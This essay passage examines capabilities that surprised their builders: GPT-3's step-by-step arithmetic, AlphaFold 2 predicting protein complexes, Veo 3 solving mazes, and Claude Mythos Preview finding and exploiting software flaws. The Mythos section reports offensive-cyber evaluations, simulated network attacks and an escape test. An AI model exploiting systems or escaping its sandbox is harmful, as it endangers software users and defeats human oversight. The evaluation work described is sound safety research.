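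OpenAI had tested GPT-3's arithmetic carefully. Brown and colleagues gave it 2,000 problems of each type, and it got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. They also searched the training text for their three-digit addition problems and found only 17 of the 2,000, so GPT-3 could not have memorised most of the answers. But they asked for each answer directly, which suggests that they neither aimed at step-by-step reasoning nor predicted how much it would help.

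Other researchers had come closer. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* traces the work on written explanations to a 2017 paper by Ling and co-authors, who, according to Wei and colleagues, trained a model from scratch to write the steps. So by 2020 researchers knew that a model could learn to write useful steps if trained to do so. According to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Nye and co-authors gave models a "scratchpad" for intermediate results in 2021, using both fine-tuning and examples in prompts. None of these accounts mentions anyone predicting that a general model would write useful steps simply because a user asked.

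*Inner Monologue* concludes that nobody predicted the effect and that people discovered it by experiment after the release. The essay doesn't report a systematic search for earlier predictions, so its conclusion is weaker evidence about outsiders than about OpenAI. Andy Matuschak's note *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* cites a 2023 paper for the claim that people discovered chain-of-thought reasoning long after OpenAI developed GPT-3. The best-known academic papers did come long after, but people playing AI Dungeon discovered it sooner.

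Step-by-step reasoning is an unusually pure example of a latent capability because GPT-3's users brought it out by changing only what they typed. Armstrong, by contrast, had to add a coil to his Audion receiver to get more from it, and Raytheon had to modify the magnetron.

### Training models to reason

Developers soon began training models to write out steps without a special prompt. One way is to have a model solve many problems, keep the solutions that reach the right answer, and fine-tune the model on them. *Inner Monologue* reports that training on such text was standard by 2023 and had produced large improvements.

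Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that leads to correct answers. Nobody has to write the steps by hand, and the model can learn approaches that were not in any example. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that models specially trained to reason were still new in 2024, and that in May 2026 one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt.

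These models can do far more than the GPT-3 of 2020 could with any known prompt, so most of their skill comes from later improvement. But developers learned from the users' discovery what kind of behaviour was worth training.

### Predictable averages and unpredictable skills

In 2022, several of GPT-3's builders, by then at Anthropic, wrote "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" with Deep Ganguli and others. The paper argues that developers can predict a model's average error but not which tasks it will be able to do. The average error falls very regularly as developers increase the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A company can therefore estimate how far a larger model will reduce the error before paying to train it.

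Their main example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these problems right. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the full GPT-3, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone who had tested only the models below 6 billion would have seen almost no sign that the full model could add three-digit numbers.

The average can fall smoothly despite such jumps because each task is a tiny part of the text a model predicts. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and that a larger model's error on those tokens drops from 5 units to zero. That improvement lowers its average error over all the text by only 0.00005 units, too little to notice on the curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average temperature for a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a particular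 day.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives two more examples, one of which is Gopher, a model from the AI company DeepMind. On a language understanding benchmark where guessing would score 25%, every version of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. These examples were chosen because the jumps were large, so they don't show that sudden jumps are typical. Brown and colleagues had found that performance on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with size.

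Signs of a skill may also appear before a model's scores improve. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the probability a model assigns to the correct answer to an addition problem can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model starts getting such problems right. Researchers disagree about how many of the sudden jumps in scores result from how answers are scored.

Ganguli and colleagues also point out that a skill may stay unknown after training, because people can type anything into a language model and the skill may not appear until somebody happens to enter the right prompt. OpenAI could not have predicted GPT-3's addition score from the error curve, but it found the skill as soon as it tested for it. It missed that GPT-3 could multiply better step by step because it did not ask for the steps in its tests. At the 2023 conference, Amodei worried that a more dangerous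 skill could go unnoticed in the same way. A developer could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks, he said, "and not even know that I've made that".

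## AlphaFold 2 and Veo 3: tasks the models were not trained for

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and Veo 3 generates video. Both are specialised AI models that can also do things their developers didn't train them to do. Within days of DeepMind publishing AlphaFold 2 in July 2021, outside scientists discovered that it could often predict how two proteins fit together. In 2025, by contrast, researchers at DeepMind's successor, Google DeepMind, deliberately searched for untrained abilities in Veo 3 and reported dozens, from outlining the objects in a photograph to solving mazes.

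### What DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years, and by 2021 researchers had done it for about 100,000 proteins out of billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained on these known structures to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error in placing the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

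The model also receives the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. If two positions in a chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

Many proteins work in complexes of several chains, but DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on one chain at a time. Jumper and colleagues found that it often predicted the right shape for a chain that joins with copies of itself. It was much less accurate when a chain got its shape mainly from contact with different proteins. They expected the ideas behind AlphaFold to work for complexes of different proteins "in a future system".

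### Two tricks in two days

The paper appeared on 15 July. On 19 July Yoshitaka Moriwaki of the University of Tokyo announced on Twitter that the existing model could predict such complexes if the user connected the two sequences with a long linker and entered them as one protein. The next day Minkyung Baek, another protein researcher, posted that the linker was unnecessary, because a large gap in the numbering between the two chains also worked.

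A typical linker repeats the amino acids glycine and serine, which form a floppy string. Evans, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Protein complex prediction with AlphaFold-Multimer*, explain that the network should identify the string as having no fixed shape and fold the proteins on either side much as it would two parts of one protein.

The gap works because of how AlphaFold 2 records position. The model receives the distance along the chain between every pair of amino acids, but Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues (2022) point out in *ColabFold* that it counts no higher than 32. Suppose two chains each have 100 amino acids, and the user numbers the second chain from 301 instead of 101. The end of the first chain and the start of the second are now 201 places apart, which the model records as 32. It also records 32 for two amino acids 90 places apart in one chain. Two such amino acids might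 lie side by side in the folded protein or on opposite sides of it, so the model has to use other evidence to place them.

AlphaFold 2 had already learned how the compact parts, or domains, of a large single-chain protein pack together. *AF2Complex predicts direct physical interactions in multimeric proteins with deep learning* points out that contacts between domains are physically no different from contacts between separate proteins. Many proteins that form complexes in bacteria are fused into one long chain in organisms such as animals and plants. The training data also gave the model indirect information about complexes, because many of the chains came from structures of whole complexes, where their partners had helped to shape them.

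So the model's training had already covered the physics of the task, and only the separate chains were new. Neither trick changed the model's weights, which makes this a latent capability, like the skills users brought out of GPT-3 by changing their prompts.

### How well the tricks worked

By 28 July 2021, Ko and Lee had tried a linker on 386 complexes, each made of a protein and a peptide, which is a short chain of amino acids (*Can AlphaFold2 Predict Protein-Peptide Complex Structures Accurately?*). AlphaFold 2 placed the peptide accurately in more than half of them. *Benchmarking AlphaFold for protein complex modeling reveals accuracy determinants* tested 152 complexes of two different proteins. The model's top-ranked prediction was close to the real structure in 43% of cases, compared with 9% for a conventional docking program, which takes the proteins' separate shapes and searches for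 a fit. But AlphaFold 2 failed to predict how antibodies attach to their targets.

In October 2021 DeepMind introduced AlphaFold-Multimer, a version trained on complexes. Evans and colleagues labeled each amino acid with its chain, matched related sequences from the same species, and focused part of the training on places where chains meet. They compared it with the linker trick on recently published complexes that had no close match in the training data. The linker figures below are AlphaFold-Multimer's results minus the improvements they report.

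| Chains in contact | Result | AlphaFold 2 with linker | AlphaFold-Multimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | At least roughly correct | 42% | 67% |
| Different | Highly accurate | 12% | 23% |
| Identical | At least roughly correct | 64% | 69% |
| Identical | Highly accurate | 29% | 34% |

For identical chains, the trick worked almost as well as the new model. Evans and colleagues suggest this is because sequences related to a single chain already contain information about how its copies touch. The new training helped much more when the chains were different, but the original model could already do a good part of that task.

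AlphaFold-Multimer still generally failed to predict how antibodies bind. In *Topological links in predicted protein complex structures reveal limitations of AlphaFold*, Hou, Xie and colleagues (2023) also found predictions in which protein chains interlocked like the links of a metal chain, which should almost never happen in nature. The older trick is still useful. *gapTrick*, a program from 2025, applies it to the original single-chain models with a gap of 200 in the residue numbering.

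DeepMind's own researchers found another use for AlphaFold 2. The model gives each amino acid a confidence score, so that users can tell which parts of a prediction to trust. A week after the main paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that low scores also help identify disordered regions, the stretches of a protein that have no fixed shape. No single predicted shape can be right for such a region, so a low score there makes sense. But a low score does not prove disorder, because Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy also drops when the model has fewer than about 30 related sequences to work from.

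### Who expected AlphaFold 2 to predict complexes

DeepMind did not intend AlphaFold 2 to predict complexes of different proteins and expected to need another system for that. But the model could predict them, and Evans and colleagues, several of whom had built it, called how well it generalised "surprising".

Some outsiders had better reason to expect it. Baek had led the work on RoseTTAFold, a similar program that also learned from single chains, and had already used a gap in the numbering to make it predict complexes. Trying this on AlphaFold 2 was an obvious next step. Even so, Mirdita and colleagues were surprised that AlphaFold 2 often did not need related sequences for the two proteins to be matched up, a step that RoseTTAFold's method involved.

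Outsiders could move quickly because DeepMind had released the code and weights, and because they could check predictions against complexes with known structures. Running the model was still hard, since its databases took up more than two terabytes. Mirdita and colleagues made it much easier to use with ColabFold, a free version that runs in a web browser. Mirdita's talk *ColabFold* (2021) describes the early experiments as "science happening live online" and reports that researchers had already used the tool to predict over 400,000 structures.

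### The search for untrained abilities in Veo 3

Google DeepMind released Veo 3 in July 2025. It generates an eight-second video from a written instruction and a starting image. Like many image and video generators, it is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and then makes new ones by starting with noise and removing it in steps.

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that large video models trained on web data might develop general visual skills, just as large language models had picked up many skills from web text. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets an instruction but no worked examples or extra training for the task.

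The researchers tested Veo 3 on 62 tasks, running each 12 times and judging the videos themselves. They treated even one success as a sign that the model had the ability, and a success rate near 100% as a sign that it was reliable. They then tested seven tasks more carefully, comparing Veo 3 with Veo 2, which had come out about three months earlier. In total they generated 18,384 videos, or about 41 hours of footage.

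Veo 3 sharpened a blurred image in all 12 attempts and traced the edges in a photograph in 11. It guided a cartoon mouse through a maze to some cheese in only two, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in one. Of the image-analysis tasks, video models are explicitly trained only to remove noise.

The maze test is the best evidence of a new skill. Wiedemer and colleagues generated the rectangular mazes at random, so Veo 3 is unlikely to have memorised the solutions. A program checked every frame for illegal moves, such as crossing a wall. Given ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes and Veo 2 solved 14%.

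Allowing ten attempts can make other results look better than they are. In one test, the models had to line up all the animals in a picture, which contained between one and nine. In up to 93% of cases, at least one of Veo 3's ten videos showed the right number. But random guessing would be right at least once in ten tries about 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. Veo 2 did about as well as random guessing. A user would also need a way to tell which of the ten videos was right.

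Veo 3's performance depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When asked to complete a random pattern so that it was symmetrical, it succeeded 68% of the time with the best of ten prompts and 4% with the worst. It also separated objects from a green background better than from a white one, possibly because so many videos use green screens. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore regard Veo 3's scores as a lower limit on what it can do.

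Some failures look harder to fix with a better prompt. On puzzles that required rotating or reflecting an object, Veo 3 did worse than guessing, and taking its most common answer from several attempts lowered its score further. This suggests a consistent mistake, and the researchers observed that it often rotated or reflected the object in the wrong direction. It also failed to tie two ropes together, find a word in a grid of letters, or show a glass breaking when it fell to the floor. Specialised programs were still better at standard tasks such as finding edges, where Veo 3 scored 0.77 and the best program 0.90.

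It is also not always clear which model solved a problem. The service that runs Veo 3 first passes the user's instruction to a language model, which rewrites it. Wiedemer and colleagues think that the correct answers to a simple Sudoku probably came from this language model. They checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate language model that can read images, could not reliably solve the mazes or symmetry puzzles from the picture alone, which makes it more likely that Veo 3 solved those itself.

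### Replies and later tests

A month later, *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning. The model could find a prominent object or follow a short, simple path, but it failed at longer plans and strict geometry. The paper concluded that Veo 3 was "not yet reliable" as a reasoner on its own, and warned that a coherent video may only replay patterns from the training data.

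Researchers also questioned how to score the videos, because a model can reach the right final picture by breaking the rules, for example by moving a piece through a wall. In a preliminary test in *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025), Veo 3.1, an updated version, scored 66% when judges looked only at the last frame but under 30% when they checked the whole video. This criticism does not apply to the original maze test, which checked every frame, but it may apply to other results, such as those on visual analogies, which were scored from a single frame.

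Tests in 2026 found the same gap between visual quality and correctness. In *ViGoR-Bench*, the Chinese model Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for the visual quality of its videos but solved only 1.6% of the reasoning problems. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) compared nine video models on 27 tasks, using a score that requires both reaching the goal and following the rules. Veo 3.1 scored 32.0 out of 100, and the best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0.

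He and colleagues kept a task only if at least one model had solved an easy example of it and at least one had failed. The benchmark leaves out tasks that all the models solve or all fail, so those scores do not mean that the models can do a third or a half of all visual tasks. They also used realistic pictures, because they found that models failed more often on abstract drawings. Some earlier tests may therefore have made video models look worse at reasoning than they are.

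*Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) found that diffusion models work on all the frames of a video at once. Their answers take shape over successive rounds of removing noise, and mostly settle in the middle rounds. A study by He and colleagues likewise found that later rounds mainly refine an early guess and seldom correct a mistake. Wiedemer and colleagues had compared a video's frames to the written steps that help a language model to reason, and called this "chain-of-frames". If the later findings also apply to Veo 3, that comparison is misleading, though the model's success rates stand.

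### What was new in Veo 3

Google DeepMind built Veo 3 to make videos, not to analyse images or solve mazes. It is harder to say what its builders predicted. In 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues expected to find general visual skills in Veo 3, but they were testing a finished product, and they thank the Veo team as a separate group. Their paper does not record any forecast that the builders made before training.

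Researchers had already suggested the general idea. In 2023 Kevin Clark and Priyank Jaini, who later helped to lead the Veo 3 study, showed that image generators could classify pictures without training for it. In 2024 Yang and co-authors proposed that video models could become as versatile as language models. This earlier work did not predict how well a particular model would solve a five-by-five maze, but it gave the Veo 3 researchers good reason to look for such abilities.

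It is also unclear how many of the tasks Veo 3 can do were new to it. Web videos show people using tools, editing photographs and solving puzzles, so the training data may have contained many examples of a task that nobody deliberately trained the model to do. Wiedemer and colleagues do not report searching the training videos for such examples. AlphaFold 2's ability is easier to trace, because its training data came from a public archive and the new task involved the same physics as the original one.

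### Outsiders and a planned search

Moriwaki needed only one striking success to make the discovery, and other scientists could repeat it straight away. Further tests showed how often the trick worked and that it failed on antibodies. The Veo 3 researchers planned from the start to measure success rates, and they published a list of failures along with their successes. But they chose the tasks themselves, so an average over all 62 tasks would be a poor guide to how Veo 3 would do on a task somebody else picked.

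A planned search can also miss abilities that nobody thinks to test. Most of the tasks for Veo 3 were already familiar from computer vision or puzzle books, and the researchers had language models as a guide. In 2021 DeepMind knew that AlphaFold 2 was weak on chains that depend on other proteins, but it looked to a new system to fix this, while Moriwaki tried a different input to AlphaFold 2.

The Veo 3 researchers at Google DeepMind made their discovery using the same paid service as the company's customers, so an outside group with enough money to generate thousands of videos could have run the same search.

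## Claude Mythos Preview and software security

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it would not offer to the public. The model had become so good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them that Anthropic gave access only to organisations that would use it for defence. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and attribute the skill to general improvements in its coding, reasoning and ability to work independently.

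Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview for software security, but the skill was not unexpected, because Anthropic and others had been testing models for it for years. They were less prepared for how good Mythos Preview would be, and how soon.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to make the program do something it should not. An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Writing one is a separate task from finding the vulnerability, and often a harder one. An attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can fix the vulnerability without one.

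In March 2026 Anthropic published the results of a project with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In two weeks Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. Anthropic's researchers then asked the model to exploit the flaws it had found. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders the advantage. A Mozilla engineer told Axios that an attacker would have had to combine these flaws with others (*Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 6 March 2026).

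A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits from the same Firefox flaws and had gained partial control 29 more times. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks, the researchers sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 groups and gave Mythos Preview five attempts starting from each, 250 in all. If the 181 successes come from those 250 attempts, the model succeeded 72% of the time.

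This is a very large improvement, though almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two Firefox flaws, which the model picked out whichever group it started from. When the researchers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

The test also left out some of Firefox's defences, including a barrier that stops an attacker who has taken over one part of the browser from reaching the rest of the computer. The 181 successes therefore don't show that Mythos Preview could break into an ordinary copy of Firefox. Carlini and colleagues report that the model got past such barriers in a different test, on a browser they do not name.

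### How Anthropic found out

Anthropic was running out of useful benchmarks before Mythos Preview existed. In late 2025 an earlier model, Opus 4.5, came close to solving all of CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities from short descriptions. The researchers built a harder test from old Firefox flaws and were surprised by how many Opus 4.6 could reproduce. But those flaws were public, and the model might have read about some of them in training, so the researchers asked it to look for unreported flaws. This led to the project with Mozilla.

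Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on CyberGym, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also tested it on 35 problems from Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, and it solved them all, ten out of ten times each. A perfect score shows that a model has at least the skill a test requires, but not how much more it has.

Carlini and colleagues turned to unknown flaws in real software because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has found, and because finding one helps the program's maintainers. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer system and gave Mythos Preview a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, formed guesses and ran the program to check them. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers ran many copies of the model and gave each a different file. A final copy reviewed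 the reports and discarded trivial ones.

Anthropic's researchers focused on mistakes in how programs use memory, partly because an automatic tool can confirm that these flaws are real. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had already tested heavily. The search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to work overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

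Carlini and colleagues claimed thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Outsiders could check few of them at first, because maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Hired experts had reviewed 198 of the reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

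The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the model separately. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level security tasks. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

Each of those tasks tests one skill. AISI had also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The difference in averages looks like a much smaller advance than the Firefox results, partly because the averages include steps from incomplete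 attacks.

Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three.

Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The System Card reports that when outside testers had an early version try to escape from a properly configured, up-to-date system, it found no new way out.

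### Harder benchmarks in May 2026

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public benchmark for writing exploits was hard enough to measure it. Two groups led by university researchers soon produced better ones. ExploitBench uses 41 now-fixed flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and leaves an important defence switched on. ExploitGym uses 898 now-fixed flaws in a wider range of software. Its standard test gives a model two hours for each flaw, with some defences switched off.

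| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, flaws exploited fully (of 41) | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved with the intended flaw (of 898) | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved with any flaw | 36 | 226 |

Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, but ExploitBench's creators checked the results and the full records of the attempts. One other model, with private software built around it, exploited two of the 41 flaws.

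The 157 successes are only 17% of ExploitGym's tasks, but many of the flaws may be impossible to exploit in this way. The benchmark's creators estimate that 60% to 70% can be exploited, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If so, Mythos Preview solved roughly a quarter of the possible tasks. These benchmarks are better evidence of a broad improvement than the Firefox test, where two flaws accounted for nearly all the successes.

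### Not trained for, but expected

Anthropic's training records could show whether the company aimed to give Claude Mythos Preview its skill in software security, but only forecasts made before the model worked could show whether the company expected that skill.

Anthropic's claim about training is narrower than it may sound. The company did train its models to program well, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements that help a model fix flaws also help it exploit them. Repairing a subtle flaw requires a close understanding of the program, which an attacker also needs. The System Card describes the training data only as a mixture of public web pages, other datasets and text from other models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it concerned security.

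There is good evidence that Anthropic expected this kind of skill. Dario Amodei, who leads the company, warned in 2023 that a model might be good at cyberattacks without anyone noticing. Anthropic had also run security benchmarks on its earlier models, which would have made little sense if it thought models could never do well on them. Even Carlini and colleagues, who call Mythos Preview a "watershed moment", write that language models' progress at writing exploits "should be no surprise". Outsiders expected it too, as AISI had tracked models' security skills since 2023. By the definition used here, the ability to find and exploit flaws was therefore not unanticipated.

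Anthropic wrote in its March post that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long. This apparent prediction deserves less weight because the writers may already have seen the gap closing. Staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, ten days before Axios reported on the Firefox work.

Someone could expect a model to develop a skill eventually without expecting this much of it in April 2026. Anthropic published no forecast that gives a date or a level, but AISI's estimates show how quickly expectations changed. AISI measures the length of the security tasks that models can complete by how long human experts would need to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, tasks would become about 2.8 times longer at the first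 rate and 5.9 times longer at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

AISI could not say how far ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was, because its set contained only six tasks of eight hours or more and the model solved all of them every time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Seven months is a modest error for a forecast, but it matters a great deal to anyone who has to fix thousands of flaws before attackers can find them.

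Part of the jump may come from small gains at each step of an exploit, which multiply over a long chain as they do in GPT-3's written arithmetic. In a 20-step exploit, for example, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 98% would raise the overall rate from about 1% to 67%. A benchmark that counts only finished exploits could therefore hide steady progress.

Another explanation is the model's size. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was on trend, given that it was larger than its predecessors as well as newer. In his view, the surprise was that Anthropic had worked out how to train such a large model usefully. He also relays the observation that *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a group of forecasters, got the timeline roughly right.

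Others were surprised that the skill existed at all. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos #2* that Anthropic had warned the American government, but many senior officials had insisted this would never happen.

### What the sceptics showed

Several critics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two attempts to reproduce Anthropic's showcase results with other models. AISLE, a security company, gave eight models the code containing one of the flaws, and all eight, including a small one that anyone could download, recognised the flaw. Results on the OpenBSD flaw were uneven. One downloadable model identified the problem and proposed essentially the real fix, while another labelled the code safe. A second company, Vidoc, reproduced the OpenBSD finding with Opus 4.6 in all three attempts.

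AISLE's test was easier than Anthropic's because it gave the models the relevant code instead of making them search a whole program for it. Even so, the results suggest that some of the ability to find flaws was latent in earlier models. This fits Carlini and colleagues' own report that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were also unimpressed. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in their code and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But people had already checked curl with several AI tools, so there may have been little left to find. This makes the result better evidence of the earlier tools' quality than of Mythos Preview's limits.

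Epoch AI found that 21 well-known organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than in a typical month of 2025, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had given partners a great deal of free use, and they might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on an older model. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits. Its main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

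### Limited access and the models that followed

Anthropic's partner programme, Project Glasswing, included large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and restricted the model to cybersecurity. It wanted partners to fix the most important systems before similar models became widely available, which Cheng and colleagues expected to happen within six to 12 months of late May.

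Competitors caught up quickly. By 30 April, AISI had tested GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. The gap is too small to rank the two models, and Epoch AI points out that some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the models' security skill was a by-product of general progress, which supports Anthropic's explanation of its origin.

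In July, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had outscored Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. According to CPO Magazine, the public could by then use a version of GPT-5.6 and a more restricted relative of Mythos called Fable, both with strong safeguards.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, took slightly longer. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found them four to seven months behind the best closed models in security skills that summer. A security executive told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at writing exploits. By October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 had reached that level. If he was right, the first such model arrived before the earliest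 date in Cheng and colleagues' forecast.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, also questioned the alarm of April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert had seen little public evidence of new harm, and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked. A wave of serious vulnerabilities and reported hacks then followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent period. This disagreement is about effects, which depend on both what models can do and how fast people fix software.

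Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise thought AI had changed the scale of attacks rather than introduced new methods. In a November speech quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he said he expected an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers could now find and exploit many more long-tolerated weaknesses.

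AISI spent five months building a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had done so in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released months earlier, never succeeded. CursDeGuvernare, a Romanian news site, reported that AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year and that progress had still exceeded them.

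OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, with safeguards, after rating its security skills "Critical", according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. AISI tested it with those safeguards off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the test network had automatic defences but no security staff, and that a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. It expected open-weight models to have comparable skills during 2027, and advised organisations to review any risk assessment made in 2025 or earlier.

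## Why uses are hard to foresee and how builders find them

In three of the seven cases, the builders predicted the capability that later attracted a lot of attention. Edison described recorded music, Roberts listed messages as a use for the ARPANET, and Anthropic expected its models to become good at exploiting software. But they misjudged how much it would matter or how soon it would arrive. In the other four, at least one capability seems to have surprised the builders.

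Some cases include more than one discovery, so the table has eleven rows.

| Technology and capability | Did the builders aim at it? | Did they predict it? | Found by | How | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonograph: music people would pay for | At most as a secondary aim | Yes, but they ranked it below dictation | A local company manager | Put a coin slot on a machine in a saloon | 12 years from the first recording |
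| Audion: strong amplification | Yes | Only in part | De Forest's team, then a telephone engineer | Experiment, then theory | About 6 years |
| Audion: generating currents | No | No | Armstrong and de Forest, among others | Experiments with feedback | About 6 years |
| ARPANET: mail | No | Yes, but they dismissed it | A programmer at the firm that built the network | Joined two existing programs | 2 years from the first links |
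| Sildenafil: erections | No | No | Volunteers in a trial | Reported a side effect | Up to 7 years from the start of the project |
| Thalidomide: a complication of leprosy | No | No sign of it | A doctor | Gave it as a sedative | 8 years from first sale |
| GPT-3: simple Python programs | No | Apparently not | OpenAI | Early tests | By about the time of publication |
| GPT-3: better arithmetic in written steps | No | Apparently not | Players of a text game | Changed the prompt | 2 months from publication |
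| AlphaFold 2: complexes of different proteins | No | No | An outside scientist | Entered two proteins as one | 4 days from publication |
| Veo 3: mazes | No | No record | Researchers at the same company | Planned tests | Within 6 months of release |
| Claude Mythos Preview: writing exploits | Not explicitly | Yes, but not the date or level | Anthropic | Benchmarks and searches for real flaws | Within 6 weeks of first internal use |

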